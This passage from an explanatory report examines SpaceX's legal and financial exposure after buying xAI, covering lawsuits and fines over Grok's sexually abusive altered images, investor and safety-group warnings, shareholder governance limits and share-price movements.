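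The accrual has shrunk relative to the AI segment's revenue. The earlier $530 million equalled about a sixth of the segment's revenue for all of 2025, while the $354 million is less than 5% of its revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Much of the new revenue came from leasing out computing power and from Cursor, a maker of coding tools that SpaceX bought, so it gives little indication of whether Grok's own revenue could cover its legal costs.

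These percentages are based only on the losses SpaceX already considers probable, and the amounts at stake are far larger. In the MoPub case alone, €250 to €2,500 for each of 11 million people would total €2.75 billion to €27.5 billion, though the full claim looks unlikely to succeed because a Dutch court has refused to let the case go ahead as a class action. The three main European and British fines over Grok could theoretically reach about $3.7 billion, based on SpaceX's 2025 revenue, which is more than ten times the August accrual.

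Insurance may not cover much of any further loss. SpaceX told investors that it carries less insurance than many other companies, and in some cases none. It gave satellites in orbit as an example, and did not say in that warning whether any policy would pay for claims over Grok's images.

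## What did critics warn of before the listing, and what has happened since?

Critics warned that buying xAI would bring SpaceX lawsuits, a damaged reputation, lost customers, a distracted chief executive and enormous bills. The lawsuits and the bills have followed. There is little public evidence of the other harms, although Grok's app had lost users by July. SpaceX listed on 12 June 2026 and raised a record $75 billion at $135 a share. The shares closed at about $132 on 4 December, and nothing published so far links changes in their price to Grok. No shareholder appears to have sued over it, and SpaceX's rules make such a lawsuit difficult.

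### The warnings of February

In one of the most detailed early warnings, published on 3 February, the day after the deal, the business site Quartz said SpaceX was taking on active cases with "names, deadlines, and prosecutors". It didn't estimate what they might cost. It also asked whether Grok's next scandal would be X's problem, xAI's or, "now that the corporate line is one line", SpaceX's. The worry is reasonable as far as public opinion goes, but it misdescribes the law because xAI remained a separate company.

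The D&O Diary, a blog about the liability of company directors and officers, agreed in *The SpaceX–xAI Merger* that the deal brought litigation and regulatory risk into SpaceX. It also called the deal a "fiduciary stress test". The fiduciary risk was unrelated to Grok's altering of photographs. Musk controlled both companies, so SpaceX's other shareholders depended on its directors to make sure they got a fair price.

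Quartz argued that SpaceX sells itself as reliable, above all to governments, and that Grok's record undermines that claim. SpaceX has billions of dollars in contracts with NASA, the Pentagon and other agencies, so a chatbot scandal could influence the officials who award future contracts.

Quartz also reported the best evidence against this. At least one very large customer, the Pentagon, wanted Grok despite the scandal. xAI already had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said that Grok would go into military networks.

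Concerns about distraction were mostly about Musk. Axios observed that his companies had long competed for his attention, and City AM's *Musk’s mega merger raises stakes for SpaceX IPO* said the deal raised questions about his focus just as SpaceX prepared to go public.

The last warning was about cash. Quartz cited a report that xAI was using about $1 billion a month. According to Tech Brew (2026), sceptics thought the purchase was a financial rescue of xAI, which also carried X's debt. Fortune (2026) pointed out how much money was already moving between Musk's companies. Tesla, for instance, had invested $2 billion in xAI and sold it $430 million of batteries in 2025. Such deals make it harder for outsiders to tell how well each company would do by itself.

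Quartz thought investors might well accept Grok's troubles as "temporary turbulence" in exchange for a share in Musk's plan for data centres in orbit.

### The letters of spring

Before SpaceX published its prospectus, former OpenAI employees and several AI safety nonprofits wrote to prospective investors. In the letter, from Page Hedley's Guidelight, they asked for Grok's incident record and a plan for governing its safety. They also asked whether SpaceX would keep competing at the frontier of AI and, if so, whether it would adopt the safety practices "upon which its peers are converging" (quoted in JBizNews' *AI Safety Coalition Urges SpaceX Investors To Weigh xAI Risks*).

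This request was more useful than most of the warnings. A list of incidents, with dates and causes, would have helped investors judge how often Grok fails, which they can't learn from a list of possible risks. SpaceX did not respond to a request for comment on the letter, and it doesn't appear to have published either document.

SpaceX settled the question about competing in July, when it released a larger Grok model that Musk compared to Anthropic's Opus models. Its safety practices are less clear, because the outside evaluation of Grok 4.20 focused on catastrophic risks rather than altered photographs.

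SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, wrote twice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In its 6 May letter, the group asked the SEC to check that SpaceX's auditor was independent and to examine the accounting for SpaceX's dealings with xAI and Tesla. Accounting Today's *SpaceX financials flagged as concern to SEC* quotes the group's worry that the listing would expose many investors "unwillingly".

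SOC sent its second letter, which concerns xAI's staff, on 16 June, four days after the shares began trading. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports SOC's complaint that the prospectus didn't mention that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March, or that Musk had posted in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC said these events should have led SpaceX to consider an impairment test, which checks whether a company can still recover the value its accounts give an asset.

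The point about staff is fairly strong. SpaceX listed "changes in personnel" among its risk factors, but nobody could have learned from that phrase that most of the founders had left. But Musk's post was public, so SpaceX could argue that investors already knew.

The point about impairment looks weaker. When one person controls both companies, as Musk did, American accounting rules normally have the buyer keep the target's existing book values. Most of xAI's $250 billion price would then never have reached the balance sheet, and SpaceX can't write down a value it never recorded. (SOC owned no SpaceX stock. SpaceX did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions about the letter.)

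### What SpaceX changed

SpaceX revised its prospectus during the spring, apparently more because of the SEC than the letter-writers. McKenna and Usvyatsky (2026), in *Post-mortem*, compared SpaceX's confidential draft with the public version and with the SEC's comments, which came out on 13 July. They found changes that matched the comments in several areas, including risk factors, shareholders' rights and the number of monthly users. The SEC had repeatedly asked why SpaceX did not give user numbers, which may be why the public now has its best official count of Grok's users.

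The SEC made 56 comments in its first letter. The average in a recent sample of 50 listings was 22, and the highest was 45. This was not a light review, although SpaceX is also far more complicated than most companies.

SpaceX must have written at least one of the Grok warnings without prompting from the SEC or SOC. On 24 April, The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reported SpaceX's warning that investigations into the images could cost it access to some markets. The SEC sent its first comments that same day, and SOC didn't write until May.

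### Why shareholders can demand so little

Three officials responsible for more than $1 trillion in public pension money wrote to SpaceX on 13 May. Relying on press reports of the draft prospectus, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026) described the planned arrangements in *Letter to SpaceX re* as the most favourable to management ever brought to American public markets at this scale.

Each share SpaceX sells to the public carries one vote, while the Class B shares that Musk and a few insiders hold carry ten each. Musk would have about 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity, based on the figures in the letter. The June prospectus put his share of the votes at about 82%.

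If a pension fund proposed that SpaceX publish the incident record that Guidelight asked for, and every shareholder except Musk voted in favour, the proposal would lose by 82 to 18. The other shareholders also could not replace him as chief executive or chair because, according to the letter, only Class B holders can remove him and he controls their vote.

SpaceX can also claim an exemption for "controlled companies", so it doesn't need a majority of independent directors. That may matter more for Grok than the voting figures do, because independent directors would normally ask whether a product is ready for release, and they can press the question without owing their jobs to the person who wants to release it.

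Shareholders who lose a vote can sometimes bring a derivative lawsuit, in which they sue the managers on the company's behalf, for example for ignoring warnings about a dangerous product. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets a public company require shareholders to hold a minimum stake, of up to 3% of its shares, to bring such a lawsuit. If SpaceX set the minimum at 3%, a shareholder would have needed about $53 billion of stock at the offer price. Levine and colleagues thought probably only Musk could meet such a threshold.

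Investors can also sue over what a company told them, usually in class actions. SpaceX has tried to block these suits too. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports that SpaceX's terms prohibit investor class actions and steer disputes into arbitration and Texas's Business Court. Lawyers told Law360 that someone will certainly challenge the arrangement, which no court has tested.

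If SpaceX hid a problem with Grok and an investor with ten shares lost $10 on each, nobody would go to arbitration over the $100. A pension fund with five million shares would have lost $50 million and might well go, but its win wouldn't help the small investor. The ban could also backfire on SpaceX, which would face an impractical number of cases if thousands of people filed separately.

No shareholder appears to have brought a securities lawsuit over Grok. That is weak evidence that investors are satisfied, partly because the shares have mostly traded near or above the offer price, so many buyers have little loss to claim. Arbitration is also usually private, so a claim could exist without the public knowing.

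Other requests to change these terms came just before SpaceX set the price on 11 June. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter from an association of large asset owners, is dated 9 June. On 10 June, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay the listing, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO* (2026). Levine and colleagues had asked SpaceX in May to give every share one vote and drop mandatory arbitration, but it did neither.

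### The case for buying anyway

The simplest answer to the critics is that buyers knew about the risk and didn't have to buy the shares if they thought it was too high. Grok's images had been in the news since January, Reuters had reported SpaceX's warning in April, and SpaceX repeated it in the prospectus.

This works well for someone who chose to buy SpaceX, but less well for people who save through index funds, which buy whatever is in the index. In a letter to the SEC, the teachers' union AFT (2026) complained of "forced investment" because changes to index rules would put SpaceX into broad funds within days of the listing. Those savers may have read nothing about Grok, and they can't sell SpaceX without selling the whole fund.

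Supporters can also say that the legal sums are small. The theoretical maximum for the three main European and British fines is about $3.7 billion, or 29 cents a share.

The remaining argument is growth, which was still mostly a promise in the spring. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) noted in May that the AI business earned about a third less in the first quarter than Twitter alone once had in a quarter. Supporters were betting on computing power rather than X. When the deal was announced in February, Ali Javaheri of the research firm PitchBook told clients that Starlink already produced cash and would gain AI revenue and help distribute AI services.

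Analysts disagreed widely about what SpaceX was worth. Morningstar valued it at $780 billion, less than half the $1.75 trillion it was seeking, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Roadshow Launches at Fixed Price* (2026). Morningstar's valuation is about $60 a share. A month later, RBC Capital Markets set a target of $225 a share in *Space, the final frontier, repriced* (2026).

Keith Snyder, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, told Fortune (2026) in June that he could get close to the market's valuation only by assuming "almost comical growth for AI". He estimated that xAI accounted for 71% of SpaceX's value. If SpaceX is valued at $2 trillion, xAI would be worth $1.4 trillion, more than five times what SpaceX had paid for it four months earlier.

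If Snyder is right, the critics had a point even though the legal sums are small, because a serious setback for the AI business would damage most of what shareholders paid for. But his figure covers the data centres as well as the chatbot, and a ban on Grok's image tool would not stop SpaceX renting computers to other companies.

### What came true

The warning about legal liability came true, as the November lawsuits show. Quartz had asked whose problem the next scandal would be, and Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, treated it as SpaceX's. He did not distinguish between the companies when he announced his case. In a statement that Silverman quotes, he accused SpaceX itself of letting Grok and X produce and spread dangerous material. SpaceX still says that abusers broke its terms and worked around its safeguards.

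Much less evidence supports the warning about government contracts. No government appears to have cancelled a SpaceX contract because of Grok, and no public evidence connects the images to Starlink's long wait in India. Officials could still be quietly choosing other suppliers on a small scale without outsiders knowing.

Grok did lose users. Average daily use of its app fell 28% between April and July, according to data from the firm Apptopia reported in PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model*, and its market share slipped from 10.6% in May to 8.7% in June. PYMNTS gives no cause, but stronger competitors could explain the fall, as could the March decision to charge for Grok Imagine. The scandal is not the obvious cause, because Grok's audience grew while the scandal was at its worst.

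Meanwhile, the AI business has found much larger customers. It now leases computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, even though both compete with Grok.

It is hard to say whether Musk has been distracted. Most of xAI's co-founders left within two months of the deal, but people leave after a takeover for many reasons. Levine and colleagues made a more concrete point about his pay. His share awards at SpaceX reportedly depend on the company's valuation, a Mars colony of a million people and data centres in space, while Tesla has promised him up to $1 trillion for meeting other targets. If those reports are complete, he earns nothing extra for making Grok safer.

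The critics correctly predicted the direction of cash spending but underestimated the amount. According to Gerut, SpaceX's capital spending reached $19.6 billion in the third quarter, or about $6.5 billion a month. That figure covers the whole company, so it isn't directly comparable with the $1 billion a month at xAI. Analysts expect capital spending to rise from about $70 billion this year to $197 billion in 2028, and debt to reach $350 billion in 2029.

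The idea that SpaceX was rescuing xAI has held up less well. SpaceX's first quarterly report as a listed company, in August, showed an operating loss of $143 million. Its second, in October, showed an operating profit of $2.79 billion, and AI revenue of $7.56 billion overtook the $5.25 billion from Starlink and related services. Those services earned $2.37 billion of the operating profit, which leaves about $400 million for AI and rockets combined. In the first quarter, AI alone had lost $2.5 billion. xAI may well have needed rescuing in February, but by autumn the AI business was no longer losing money on that scale. Most of that improvement probably has little to do with Grok.

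### The share price and the November lawsuits

SpaceX priced its shares on 11 June in the largest initial public offering in history, according to Law360's *Gibson Dunn, Davis Polk Launch SpaceX's Record $75B IPO*. Grok evidently did not deter investors. The second and last prices in this table are calculated, the second from Fortune's rounded market value.

| Date | Share price | Compared with the offer |
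|---|---|---|
| 11 June | $135 | Offer price |
| 15 June | About $150 | 11% higher |
| 28 October | $145.23 | 8% higher |
| 27 November, early morning | $127.44 | 6% lower |
| 4 December | About $132 | 2% lower |

The shares fell 12% in the 30 days to 27 November. Oregon and Virginia sued on 23 November, nearly four weeks into that period. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026) does not attribute the fall to the lawsuits or to any other cause. Musk can't have caused it by selling, because he agreed before the listing not to sell any shares until 2027.

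The shares then rose 6% when trading resumed after Thanksgiving, according to EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026). If they traded at roughly $127.44 before the holiday, the rise took them back to about $135, within a week of two states suing the company.

The size of the fall is another reason to doubt that Grok caused it. A drop of nearly $18 a share took about $233 billion off SpaceX's value, more than 60 times the combined maximum of the three European and British fines. Investors could have feared something worse than fines, such as a ban on Grok in a large market, but nobody appears to have reported that they did. SpaceX's value also moves by hundreds of billions of dollars in a month, so the effect of a lawsuit worth a few hundred million would not be visible.
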